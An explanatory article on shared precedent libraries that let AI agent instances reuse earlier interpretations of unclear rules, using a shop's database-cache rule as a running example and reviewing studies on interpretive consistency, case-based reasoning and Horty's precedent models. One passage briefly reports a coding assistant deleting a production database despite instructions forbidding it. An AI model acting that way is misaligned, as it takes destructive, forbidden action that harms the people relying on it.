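# Precedent libraries of rule interpretations shared among AI agents

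## What a precedent library for AI agents is

A precedent library for AI agents is a searchable store of past decisions about what a rule means. Several copies or versions of an AI model consult it when the rule is unclear in the case before them. Courts have long done something similar. When a statute is unclear, a judge looks up how earlier judges applied it to similar facts, and later judges can look up her decision and reasons in turn. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes judging in roughly this way and argues that language models now do the same kind of work, since they too interpret words and choose among possible actions. For both courts and agents, a precedent is an earlier decision that is a reason to decide a later, similar case the same way.

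### Agents, instances and a rule about a database

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can change things as well as describe them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list modifying code and managing databases among the jobs agents already do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. A company may run hundreds of instances, or running copies, of a model at once, and they share no memory unless a system gives them one. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. A new session can use what an earlier one worked out only if it was recorded in an instructions file or in notes the agent saved.

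Suppose an online shop runs coding agents under the rule "do not change production data without approval". Production data are the live records that customers and staff depend on. One agent is fixing a page that shows daily sales totals. The totals are out of date because the page takes them from a cache, a stored copy of earlier results, which nobody has refreshed for days. The cache is inside the production database, so it is unclear whether rebuilding it counts as changing production data.

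There is a decent case for yes. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, such a cache can be a "materialized view". According to the manual page *REFRESH MATERIALIZED VIEW*, the command that rebuilds one replaces all its contents and discards the old ones, so the rebuild removes rows from the live database. The case for no is that every total can be recalculated from the shop's order records, which the rebuild leaves alone, and that whoever wrote the rule was presumably worried about losing orders. PostgreSQL's permissions do not settle the question, because holding the privilege required to run the command shows only that the agent is able to run it.

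A precedent library is meant for open-textured rules, whose words leave some cases undecided. Many agent failures don't involve this kind of uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues recall that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. No sensible interpretation of those instructions allowed the deletion, so a store of past interpretations would have helped little.

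### Why the words leave cases open

Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on two handicaps of anyone who regulates the future, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Whoever wrote the shop's rule had both. They did not think of caches, so they never had to decide whether the rule was meant to prevent the loss of records or to prevent any change that a human had not looked at. A better draft could mention caches, but it would still omit something else. Drafters also choose broad words on purpose, because such words can cover circumstances that nobody foresaw (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*).

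A reading is a decision about what a rule means for a particular set of facts. To measure how much readings differ, He et al. turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into plain rules and asked five openly available models whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Some of those rules are very vague (for example, that the model should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit"), so a company with rules about databases and refunds should probably expect less disagreement.

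### Why copies of one model disagree

Copies of a single model can also reach different decisions, and chance is the simplest cause. A language model picks each next piece of text by sampling from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options. For *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one person write 310 requests meant to be close calls under nine public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times, and for 65 of them it approved at least once and denied at least once. A borderline case is one that the same model decides differently on repeated tries. Four tries will miss some of these cases, because a model that approves a request one time in ten will still deny it four times in a row about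 two-thirds of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often models that grade answers reversed their verdicts on repeated trials. The rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably arises because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. With software that made the arithmetic independent of the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Settings that enforce repeatable output slow a system by roughly a third.

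Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. All the models had low scores. The score measures consistency of success on whole tasks, so it is only indirect evidence of how consistently agents interpret rules.

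Even perfect repeatability would guarantee the same answer only to the same input, and two instances in the shop will rarely have identical input. One may have a short instruction file and another a long one. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such differences. They had six models judge 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models, once with each rule alone and once with the full set. Depending on the model, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot calls melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving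 regulated advice, but not when it saw that rule among the others. A rule about acting within an agreed scope of autonomy, which closely resembles the shop's database rule, was also among those applied more leniently in the full set.

The last cause is a change of model. He and colleagues found that all five of their models leaned towards broad readings, some more strongly than others, but that most leaned narrow on a few rules. A model that reads the database rule broadly stops and asks for approval, while one that reads it narrowly rebuilds the cache. If the shop replaces one with the other, its rule changes in practice even though the wording stays the same. It is harder to say how much readings drift between successive models from one maker, because the panel mixed three makers and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

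### Case-based reasoning

Computer scientists worked on the reuse of past decisions long before language models existed. They call the method case-based reasoning, and Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the standard description of it as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution to the new problem.
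3. Revise the proposal after testing it.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

Their first example is a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier. He starts from the earlier diagnosis and treatment, and afterwards he has one more case to remember. The method also keeps failures and the reasons for them, so that nobody repeats them. It has been used on legal questions since the early systems. HYPO, built by researchers who worked with legal scholars, used precedents to interpret a dispute and produce arguments for both sides.

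Language models fit into the cycle easily. *Memento* (2025) describes an agent that retrieves a past case from memory, has the model adapt it, and stores the new situation, the action taken and a score for how well it went. This adds to the memory without changing the model. The *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) attributes the lasting appeal of case-based reasoning partly to its ability to handle ill-defined problems and to explain its answers by pointing to a precedent.

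Rule interpretations fit the third step less well. Aamodt and Plaza have the proposed solution tested in the real world or by a teacher. A real-world test can show whether a treatment worked, but not whether a rule was read correctly, because the sales page can show perfect totals after a rebuild that the rule forbade. The test therefore has to come from a teacher, here somebody with the authority to say what the rule means. Without such a person, there is no obvious way to find the library's mistakes.

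### The life of an entry

The instance at the sales page searches the library for the database rule and finds nothing about caches, so it has to decide alone. It takes the rule to protect records that the shop could not restore, checks that every row in the cache comes from the order records, and rebuilds. Then it writes an entry, one record in the library. With invented details, the entry might look like this:

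| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Do not change production data without approval", version 2 |
| Question | Does rebuilding a stale cache inside the production database count as changing production data? |
| Facts | The cache holds daily sales totals. The shop can recompute all of them from its order records. The rebuild replaces the cached rows and leaves the orders alone. |
| Recorded outcome | ALLOW without approval |
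| Reasons | The rule protects records that the shop could not restore, and the rebuild puts none of these at risk. |
| Limits | Does not cover a cache that holds anything the shop cannot recompute. |
| Decided by | A coding agent, model version A; no human review |
| Earlier entries relied on | None |
| Status | Unconfirmed |

The recorded outcome is separate from the facts, so someone could change ALLOW to DENY without changing any of the facts. The lines on who decided and on earlier entries give the entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it rested on. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a library of cases for steering chatbots. They say a complete entry needs a judgement as well as a case, and warn that a case missing key details may make a weak precedent.

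The next step is to index the entry, which means choosing the features that later searches will use to find it. Aamodt and Plaza remark that a physician's memory should respond to a patient's symptoms and not to hair colour. Likewise, this entry should be indexed by the fact that the shop can recompute the contents, not by the word "cache". Feng and colleagues got such features from 20 legal experts, who in six workshops named the facts that would change their view of a chatbot's legal advice. For a question from a mobile game company, these included whether minors play and whether the advertisers also collect data.

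A week later another instance finds a stale table of monthly totals, retrieves the entry and follows it. A third instance also retrieves the entry, but in its case staff have since deleted all orders older than two years. The cache holds the only surviving totals for those years, and a rebuild would erase them. This instance distinguishes the precedent, meaning that it declines to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters, and it asks for approval. Eventually a database administrator reads the entry. She may confirm it, correct it (perhaps rebuilds should wait until night) or withdraw it. She overrules it if she declares that the reading was wrong or no longer holds, so that later instances do not follow it.

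### Hopes, the main fear and three design choices

Supporters of such libraries hope above all that agents will treat like cases alike. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the legal doctrine of precedent similarly in its glossary, as requiring courts to apply the law in the same manner to cases with the same facts. A library would also give auditors a record to read and save instances from working out the same question hundreds of times. The main fear is that sharing interpretations can also spread mistakes. An instance that misreads a rule would make only one mistake without a library, but its entry in a library can pass that mistake to every instance that retrieves it.

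Much depends on who writes the entries. Agents can write them, and Claude Code already saves notes based on its users' corrections and preferences. Feng and colleagues instead start from real questions, have a model generate variations, and ask members of the public to judge which replies are appropriate. A shop could also let its agents draft entries and have the administrator approve each one, which takes up her time and would probably slow the library's growth.

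Designers must also decide whether entries bind. An instance must follow a binding precedent unless it can show that the current case is relevantly different or somebody with authority has overruled the precedent; it need only consider a persuasive one. An entry that a language model merely reads is persuasive in practice, even if it is labeled binding. Anthropic's documentation, for example, says that Claude treats instruction files and saved notes as context, not enforced configuration, and that a user who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides should install a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool.

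A library may be open to one project, all of a company's agents, or the public. Publishing it lets outsiders read the entries, including people who are harmed by an interpretation and could argue that it is wrong. It also shows dishonest customers which facts to claim. A library can remain in use after the model that filled it is replaced. Feng and colleagues store their cases outside the model and count it as an advantage that a different model can use them.

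## Whether past decisions guide better than written rules in online communities

Building a precedent library and checking its entries take effort, so a company should first ask whether it could get consistent readings more easily by rewording the unclear rule or telling every instance how to interpret it. He et al. tried both on rules they had adapted from Claude's constitution. On the rules with the most disagreement, at least one of their five models dissented in more than 85% of the conversations.

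### Rewording a rule or prescribing how to read it

He and colleagues measured disagreement by Shannon entropy. Take one conversation and one rule, and let *p* be the share of interpreters who find that the chatbot's reply complies. The entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the interpreters split evenly. Among twelve interpreters, one dissenter gives about 0.41 and four dissenters give about 0.92.

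In the rewording test, the twelve interpreters were one model, Qwen2.5-32B, given twelve instructions adapted from the principles American judges use to interpret statutes. One instruction was to read narrowly and stick to the text, and another was to read broadly and follow the purpose. The researchers picked the five rules the interpreters disagreed on most. They showed a smaller model some of the contested conversations, had it propose new wordings, and kept the wording with the lowest entropy. In a second version, they trained the smaller model to write the revisions and rewarded it for staying close to the original text.

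On 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, the best new wordings reduced the average entropy of the five rules from 0.265–0.413 to 0.016–0.096.

One of the rewrites shows that some of this improvement comes from demanding less of the chatbot. The original rule required it to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new one forbids it to "promote or condone" them. A chatbot that hands out a cake recipe plainly does not promote torture, but whether it discourages and opposes torture depends on how literally one takes the words. A chatbot that stayed neutral while a user praised torture might satisfy the new rule and still break the old one. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions that He and colleagues selected. The researchers nevertheless warn that agreement among interpreters does not guarantee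 that a rule still does what its author intended.

The online shop could try the same thing. A rule like "Ask for approval before any command that writes to the production database" would settle the argument about the cache, but agents would have to ask for permission very often.

To test the other remedy, He and colleagues reused their five separate models and the five rules on which those models disagreed most. Each model judged every conversation once without guidance and once under each of the twelve instructions. On all five rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no guidance. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

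Telling the models to read rules broadly or narrowly also reversed many verdicts in all five. Either instruction could get the shop's agents to agree with each other, but the shop must still choose one, and the one it chooses may suit the database rule but not the refund rule.

### Rules that change their meaning in company

Real agents work under many rules at once, which causes a further problem. A reply that breaks one rule breaks the set, so a model's verdict on the whole set should match its strictest verdict on any single rule. Liao and colleagues found that the two verdicts differed in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the model, and in 40–80% with all 57. This happened because the models read each rule more leniently when they could see the others, not because they combined their verdicts incorrectly. When a model judged every rule and the whole set in one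 answer, its overall verdict nearly always followed from the individual ones.

Careful prompting did not reliably reduce the inconsistency. Making the models go through the rules one by one reduced it in three of the six, but increased it in Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded one model, Gemma 4 31B, when its verdict on the whole set of rules agreed with what its separate verdicts implied, and its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on conversations it had not trained on. Consistency alone does not settle whether the agents should be strict or lenient because, as they point out, one could equally train the single-rule verdicts to be as lenient as the overall ones.

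A model also revised the ruleset itself. The two best revisions added rules about which rules take priority and when exemptions apply. They made 17.8% and 21.4% of the test conversations consistent, but made another 4.0% inconsistent.

Each interpretation of a rule in a precedent library depends on what else the agent had in front of it. The shop's entry about the cache names the database rule and its version but none of the other rules in force, so an instance with a longer rulebook might disagree with the entry even though the facts are the same. The entry should also list the other rules that were in force.

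These remedies can all make agents agree, but they add no information about what the rule's author would have wanted in a case the wording leaves open. Past decisions by the author, or by someone who speaks for the author, provide that information, and online communities have many such decisions.

### Case Law Grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared past decisions with written guidelines as a basis for judging online comments.

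1. Retrieve past cases that resemble the new one.
2. Select the ones that really are precedents for it.
3. Derive the new decision from the decisions in the selected cases.

A program called an embedding model turns each comment into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for comments that have similar meanings. The system then retrieves the 15 past comments whose lists are closest to the new comment's. Online communities rarely have anything like the indexes lawyers use, which sort cases by legal issue and jurisdiction, so Chen and Zhang use text similarity as a simple substitute.

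In the selection step, a person or a language model decides whether each retrieved case applies. A case applies if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same outcome. If a critical circumstance differs, the decision-maker distinguishes the case and sets it aside. Nobody has to write an argument, because that would take too long for thousands of comments. The list of selected cases still records the basis for each decision, so two moderators who disagree about a comment can compare their lists and find the past case they judged differently.

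The last step is a majority vote based on the outcomes of the selected precedents. Suppose a new comment invites readers to join the chat server of a Roblox game, and the decision-maker accepts five of the 15 retrieved cases as precedents. If moderators removed four of those comments and kept one, the method removes the new comment. In a tie, it follows the outcome of the most similar precedent. The selected precedents are binding because the decision-maker cannot override the result.

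Two details of the procedure matter to anyone copying it. If the decision-maker rejects all 15 cases, the method treats them as tied and adopts the outcome of the most similar one, so it always produces an answer, even when the decision-maker has just judged that nothing in the library applies. That may be tolerable for comments, but the shop's agent ought to ask for approval at that point. The language model also sees the past outcome while it decides whether a case is relevant. A model that already leans towards removal could pick the removals and discard the rest, so its own view of the comment can still affect the decision through the choice of precedents.

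### What the precedents added

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. For the first, they recruited 35 people who frequented the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus or r/AmItheAsshole (where users ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict). Participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from their own community, and a decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done.

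In the second task, sixty crowd workers rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. One group had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one, and the other had also been targets. The correct answer in this task was the average rating from an earlier sample of the same kind of people, rounded to a whole number.

Some participants worked from retrieved cases and others from written rules. The Reddit rules were the community's published guidelines, and the toxicity rules were a list adapted from the original raters' instructions. The researchers then repeated both conditions with a language model in place of the participants. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from using binding precedents instead of written rules.

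| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |

These improvements are big, and they appear in four of the five groups for both people and the model. The human results are shakier than they look, however. Each participant judged a batch of ten comments, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch, so its 23.3 points are based on just ten comments. Chen and Zhang also tested each group separately at the usual 5% level. After a Holm correction for running five tests, all four of the language model's gains remain significant. The only human gain that does is the one for raters who had never been targets, and it is right at the threshold.

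The comparison also put the written rules at a slight disadvantage. Both groups of toxicity raters got the same list, although the researchers chose the groups because they rate differently. Participants could not have learned from a single list where one group draws the line between a 3 and a 4, but they could have learned it from a few posts with that group's own ratings. The Reddit guidelines were specific to each community, but nobody had reworded the published versions to remove ambiguities, as He and colleagues did with their rules. The study shows that precedents work better than ordinary guidelines, but the gap might be smaller for more carefully written ones.

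Still, there is good reason to expect some gap, because moderators enforce unwritten norms and past removals contain information about them. The exception, r/AmItheAsshole, fits this explanation fairly well. Its moderators tend to be lenient even about doubtful comments, such as stories that may be made up. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents have less to clear up in a community so tolerant of ambiguity, but they did not test the idea.

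The language model was gpt-4-turbo-preview, which is several generations old. A current model may benefit more from written guidelines, in which case precedents would add less.

### Binding force and the number of cases

After selecting precedents, the human participants also made their own decisions, which could go against the precedents they had picked. This let Chen and Zhang separate two explanations for the gains. If people only needed to see examples, their own decisions should have improved as well.

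In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, people who read the cases and then decided freely were not significantly more accurate than people who read the guidelines. On r/AmItheAsshole, people who decided freely after reading the cases were 20 points more accurate than those who read the guidelines, a significant difference, while binding precedents brought no significant improvement.

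One plausible explanation is that a vote over several past decisions reduces the effect of the judge's own quirks, which can return when the judge decides freely. In a community where the retrieved cases are a poor guide, the same vote would prevent people from using their better judgment. The samples are too small to conclude much more. The comparison also covered only people, because the researchers could not fit all the precedents into a single prompt for their model.

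The evidence on how many cases to retrieve is mixed. The abstract of *Case Law Grounding* describes retrieving more cases as beneficial, but the detailed results show no consistent relation between the number of cases and accuracy. The researchers worked out what accuracy would have been with 1, 3, 5 or 10 cases by ignoring precedents selected from further down the list. For r/Coronavirus, accuracy levelled off at about five cases, while for r/Games it was still rising at ten. Results with one or three cases were erratic. Sometimes no case in such a short list had the right outcome, so even a perfect choice of precedents would have failed.

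Chen and Zhang advise retrieving enough cases to reach the plateau. This is hard in practice because finding the plateau requires a set of cases with known correct answers.

### A larger test with newer models

In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They tested two System One Models, Jev and Laya, which take ordinary text as input but return a choice from a list or a probability instead of a written reply. Unlike Chen and Zhang, they kept the written rules in both conditions. The model saw all the rules that applied, either alone or with the five most similar past decisions, and chose from the same list of answers each time. The difference in results between the conditions therefore measures what precedents add to rules.

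The comments came from two collections. PluRule consists of pairs of Reddit comments, one that broke a rule of its community and one that did not. HateModerate consists of sentences sorted under 41 policies from Facebook's hate speech rules. For an answer to count as right, the model had to identify the exact rule a comment broke or correctly label it as breaking none. The table gives the percentage of right answers when both models received the same content.

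| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule test set, all communities | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook hate speech policies | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev improved by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points. In the six large communities, nearly all of the gain came from comments that broke a rule. With precedents, Jev identified the broken rule in 62.3% of these comments, up from 37.1%, and it recognized harmless comments about as often as before.

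Half the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a program that approves everything would score 50%. On the full test set, Jev scored below 50% with the rules alone and above it with precedents. Mazzoni and Failla cite a published score of 57.7% for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, when it could also see the surrounding discussion. Written community rules are evidently hard to apply even for fairly recent models.

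In the six-community test, the precedents could include decisions made after the comment being judged, which no real library would contain. A smaller check took precedents only from a separate training set and used a fuller version of the input. Jev's score rose from 56.1% to 67.5% on one sample and from 55.2% to 68.1% on another, so the gain does not depend on access to later decisions.

The improvement was much smaller across all communities than in the six large ones, probably largely because there were fewer similar cases to draw on. Each of the six supplied between 687 and 1,583 pairs of decided comments. In the full test set, many violations had no precedent under the same rule among the five that the system retrieved. For rules about post titles, only 14.8% of violations had one, and precedents raised Jev's accuracy from 35.8% to 38.1%. For a mixed group of rules that fit no other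 category, 62.7% had one, and accuracy rose from 51.4% to 60.7%. The pattern is loose, since precedents hardly helped with rules that demand evidence, even though many violations of those rules also had a precedent under the same rule.

### Could precedents replace the rules?

Mazzoni and Failla also gave the models precedents without any rules, which addresses the question most directly. Jev scored 72.5% in the six communities with precedents alone and 65.1% with precedents and all the rules, so the rules at first seem unnecessary.

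Much of this advantage comes from the task being easier. Without the full list of rules, the model could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that appeared in the retrieved violations. This shorter list gave it fewer wrong answers to choose from, but sometimes left out the correct one. On the full Reddit test set, Jev identified the broken rule in 26.5% of violations with precedents alone and in 43.9% when the complete rules were added, though it then also flagged more comments that broke no rules.

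The fairer comparison keeps the short list and adds the text of the rules on it. This barely changed Jev's scores, which went from 72.5% to 71.1% in the six communities, from 58.3% to 58.2% on the full test set and from 50.9% to 50.8% on the Facebook policies. So the wording of the rules added little once Jev had a few relevant decisions, but it mattered for comments when no similar one had been decided yet.

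A new library has many such gaps. For the first few months, the shop's agents would find nothing relevant to most questions and would have to rely on the rules, so rewording the rules would still be useful. Chen and Zhang also see cases as a complement to rules, and mention research on community governance in which people used cases both to draft rules and to argue over ambiguous instances.

### Where precedents helped little or did harm

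Laya, the open-source model of the two, benefited much less from precedents. Its score fell slightly in the six communities and rose by only about a point on the full Reddit set. It did improve on the Facebook policies, but from a very low starting score. With the rules alone, it had flagged nearly everything, so it caught every violation but rarely named the right policy.

The same weakness appeared in three further tests, in which the models judged whether posts were offensive or unsafe without a written policy. Mazzoni and Failla measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad post a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. On OLID, a collection of English tweets, five labeled precedents lowered Laya's AUROC from 0.800 to 0.702 and raised the share of tweets it called offensive from 34.3% to 74.3%.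 The examples apparently made Laya more likely to call any tweet offensive, but no better at distinguishing offensive tweets from inoffensive ones.

Jev's gains were small on some of these tests too. On HateXplain, another collection of social media posts, its AUROC rose only from 0.749 to 0.755. On OLID it rose from 0.789 to 0.816, but when Jev had to pick a label instead of giving a probability, precedents reduced its accuracy from 74.4% to 73.5%. Both models benefited on ModerationBench, a set of posts from the social network Bluesky, where Jev's AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.936.

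Jev and Laya are specialized models, and general-purpose ones may behave differently. Mazzoni and Failla reproduce some of the scores that ModerationBench reports for general-purpose models given either the full policy or specially constructed examples. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. On a random sample of posts, GPT-5.6 scored 41 with the policy and 42 with examples, Gemini 3.5 scored 60 and 59, and Gemma 4 scored 52 and 47. This suggests that a strong model with a detailed policy may gain little from switching to cases, but the evidence is weak because constructed examples are not the same as retrieved decisions.

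These results also qualify the finding about binding force. Jev improved even though it was free to ignore the precedents. In four of Chen and Zhang's five groups, people improved significantly only when they had to follow the precedents, while the r/AmItheAsshole group did so only when the precedents were optional. Perhaps models use examples more readily than most people do. But the two studies differ in many other ways (Jev also had the rules, for example), so it would be rash to conclude that precedents need not bind agents.

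A library can also help an agent know when to ask for help. Given both rules and precedents, Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 45.0% of its decisions in the six communities. Of those decisions, 79.5% were right, compared with 65.1% of all its decisions. A platform could accept the confident decisions and send the rest to a moderator. About one in five of the accepted decisions would still be wrong, which is too many for commands that alter a live database.

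### From moderators' decisions to an agent's own readings

The two studies are not enough to support precedent libraries among agents, because both used human decisions as precedents and measured success against human decisions, usually from the same source. When a system predicts r/Games moderators' decisions from their earlier ones, a high score means that past decisions help predict future ones by the same people. That is a sensible measure for a community norm, since the moderators' practice largely settles what the norm is.

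An agent's reading of the database rule has no such standing. The rule belongs to the shop, and the agent that decided the cache question was guessing at what the shop wanted. Other agents that follow its entry will agree with that agent, but nothing in these studies implies that they will agree with the shop. A researcher who stored a model's own readings and then scored later copies against them would very likely find high "accuracy", but that score wouldn't measure whether any of them had read the rule correctly.

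Combining many fallible readings might still produce a good one. If instances read a rule correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five past readings would be right about 84% of the time, so a vote like the one in Case Law Grounding would help.

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so their readings are not independent. Even across models from different makers, He and colleagues found a shared tendency towards broad readings. If the readings were independent, a majority of five would still be wrong about 68% of the time on a kind of case that the model gets wrong 60% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only when the model is right more often than not, and without outside checks nobody can tell whether it is. If later instances also consult earlier entries before writing their own, their readings are even less independent.

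Human precedents can also be wrong. Moderators are inconsistent and sometimes biased, and Mazzoni and Failla warn that retrieval may reproduce these flaws, and that provenance makes the risk visible but doesn't remove it. Community norms also change, so someone has to retire old decisions, just as a content platform must update its case library when its rules change. But a community can at least correct its moderators through appeals or complaints, and the corrected decisions become new precedents.

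Chen and Zhang justify retrieval by text similarity by arguing that a comment's text contains everything relevant to the case, but the text of a request in the shop often does not. The two requests to rebuild a stale table of sales totals might read almost identically, although only one rebuild would have destroyed figures that the shop could not recompute. A search by wording would return the earlier permission as an excellent match. The agent would have to inspect the database before searching, and the entry would have to list which facts to look for.

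The studies lend more support to a library whose entries the database administrator has decided or confirmed. Her decisions relate to the shop's rule roughly as moderators' decisions relate to a community's norms, which suggests that agents would predict her wishes better if they could see a few relevant ones. The gain might be modest for strong models and would depend on the library containing similar cases. For entries that no one has reviewed, the right experiment would have some agents write interpretations and others reuse them, then score the results against what the rule's owner would have decided. It would also have to include some wrong entries, since an agent may follow a recorded outcome even when it is a mistake. The experiment with refund requests examines this problem directly.

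## When an earlier decision binds a later one

An agent can go wrong by following a mistaken entry or by following a sound entry that does not apply to its case. Telling these errors apart requires a test for when an entry applies. In Case Law Grounding, the decision-maker judged whether each retrieved case was a precedent, without having to say which differences mattered. Researchers in AI and law, a field that dates from the 1970s, have tried to make that judgment explicit.

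### Comparing cases by factors

Their basic tool is the factor, a fact that counts in favor of one side. In a dispute over trade secrets, for example, a bribe to one of the owner's employees favors the owner. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley developed with Edwina Rissland, used typical fact patterns of this kind to argue about American trade secrets cases. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, describe its arguments as an exchange in three steps. Applied to an agent that wants to rebuild a cache at noon, the exchange would go like this:

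1. The side in favor of rebuilding cites the past case that shares the most factors with the new one, such as the sales page entry.
2. The side against it points to a difference that helps its own position, perhaps that this rebuild would stop customers from ordering. It also cites a past case that came out the other way.
3. The side in favor distinguishes that counterexample.

CATO, Vincent Aleven's program for teaching law students to argue from cases, arranged 26 factors in a hierarchy, which allowed arguments about the general point behind a factor. Suppose the shop could recompute the cache in the old case, while in the new case it can't but has a tested backup. The facts differ, but both mean the shop can get its data back, so one can argue that the difference is unimportant. CABARET, by Rissland and David Skalak, combined comparisons like HYPO's with reasoning from written rules, and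 applied both to ill-defined terms in those rules. The shop has a similar problem with "change production data".

HYPO and CATO find good arguments for both sides but do not determine which side must win. An agent in the middle of a task needs to know whether earlier decisions leave it free to choose.

### Horty's two models

The philosopher John Horty has tried to explain when an earlier decision binds a later one in the common law, the part of English and American law that judges build up case by case. For Horty (2025), the difficulty is that earlier decisions constrain later courts but also leave them free to deal creatively with new situations. He developed two models of how this can work, and Mullins (2026) defines both concisely in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*.

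For the shop, let the possible outcomes be ALLOW (rebuild without approval) and ASK (get approval first). Five factors are enough for an example:

| Factor | Favors | Present when |
|---|---|---|
| recomputable | ALLOW | The shop can recalculate everything in the cache from other records. |
| outdated | ALLOW | Staff are relying on old figures. |
| backup | ALLOW | The shop has a tested backup of the cache. |
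| live | ASK | The rebuild replaces rows in the production database. |
| blocking | ASK | Customers cannot place orders while the rebuild runs. |

Let *s* be one outcome and *t* the other. The facts of a case are a set of factors *X*. The factors in *X* that favor *s* form the subset *X*ˢ, and those that favor *t* form *X*ᵗ. A reason is a set of factors that all favor the same outcome. A decided case is then

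*c* = ⟨*X*, *R*, *s*⟩

where *R* is the reason the decision-maker gave for outcome *s*. *R* must be contained in *X*ˢ (written *R* ⊆ *X*ˢ), because a decision cannot rest on factors that were absent. The sales page entry becomes

*c*₁ = ⟨{recomputable, outdated, live}, {recomputable}, ALLOW⟩

The result model ignores *R*. A precedent with facts *X* and outcome *s* controls a new case with facts *Y* only if

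*X*ˢ ⊆ *Y*ˢ and *Y*ᵗ ⊆ *X*ᵗ

An earlier decision binds a new case only if the new case has every factor that favored the earlier outcome and no additional factor against it, so that it is at least as strong for the same side. This makes precedents narrow. If the shop can recompute another cache but nobody is relying on its figures, the factor "outdated" is missing and the sales page entry does not bind, even though the only reason the agent gave in that entry was that the shop could recompute the contents.

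The reason model takes the stated reason seriously. A decision shows that its reason outweighs the opposing factors that were present. Formally, if *U* is a reason for *t* and *V* is a reason for *s*, the case *c* ranks *U* below *V* when

*U* ⊆ *X*ᵗ and *R* ⊆ *V*

The sales page entry therefore gives the ranking {live} < {recomputable}. It also gives {live} < {recomputable, outdated}, since adding a factor in favor cannot make a reason weaker. The library's priority order collects the rankings from all its entries. The library is inconsistent if this order contains both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* for some reasons *U* and *V*. An agent may make any decision that keeps the library consistent, and it must choose an outcome if every decision for the opposite outcome would make the library inconsistent.

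Under these definitions, a decision ⟨*X*, *R*, *s*⟩ conflicts with an opposite decision ⟨*Y*, *Q*, *t*⟩ exactly when *R* ⊆ *Y* and *Q* ⊆ *X*, meaning the reason for each was also present in the other case. The two decisions then imply opposite rankings of *R* and *Q*. A program can test a decision against each entry with two subset checks.

### One entry and three later decisions

| Case | Facts | Decision and reason | Result in the reason model |
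|---|---|---|---|
| Sales page | recomputable, outdated, live | ALLOW: recomputable | Gives {live} < {recomputable} |
| Unused report | recomputable, live | ALLOW: recomputable | Required |
| Noon rebuild | recomputable, outdated, live, blocking | ASK: blocking | Permitted |
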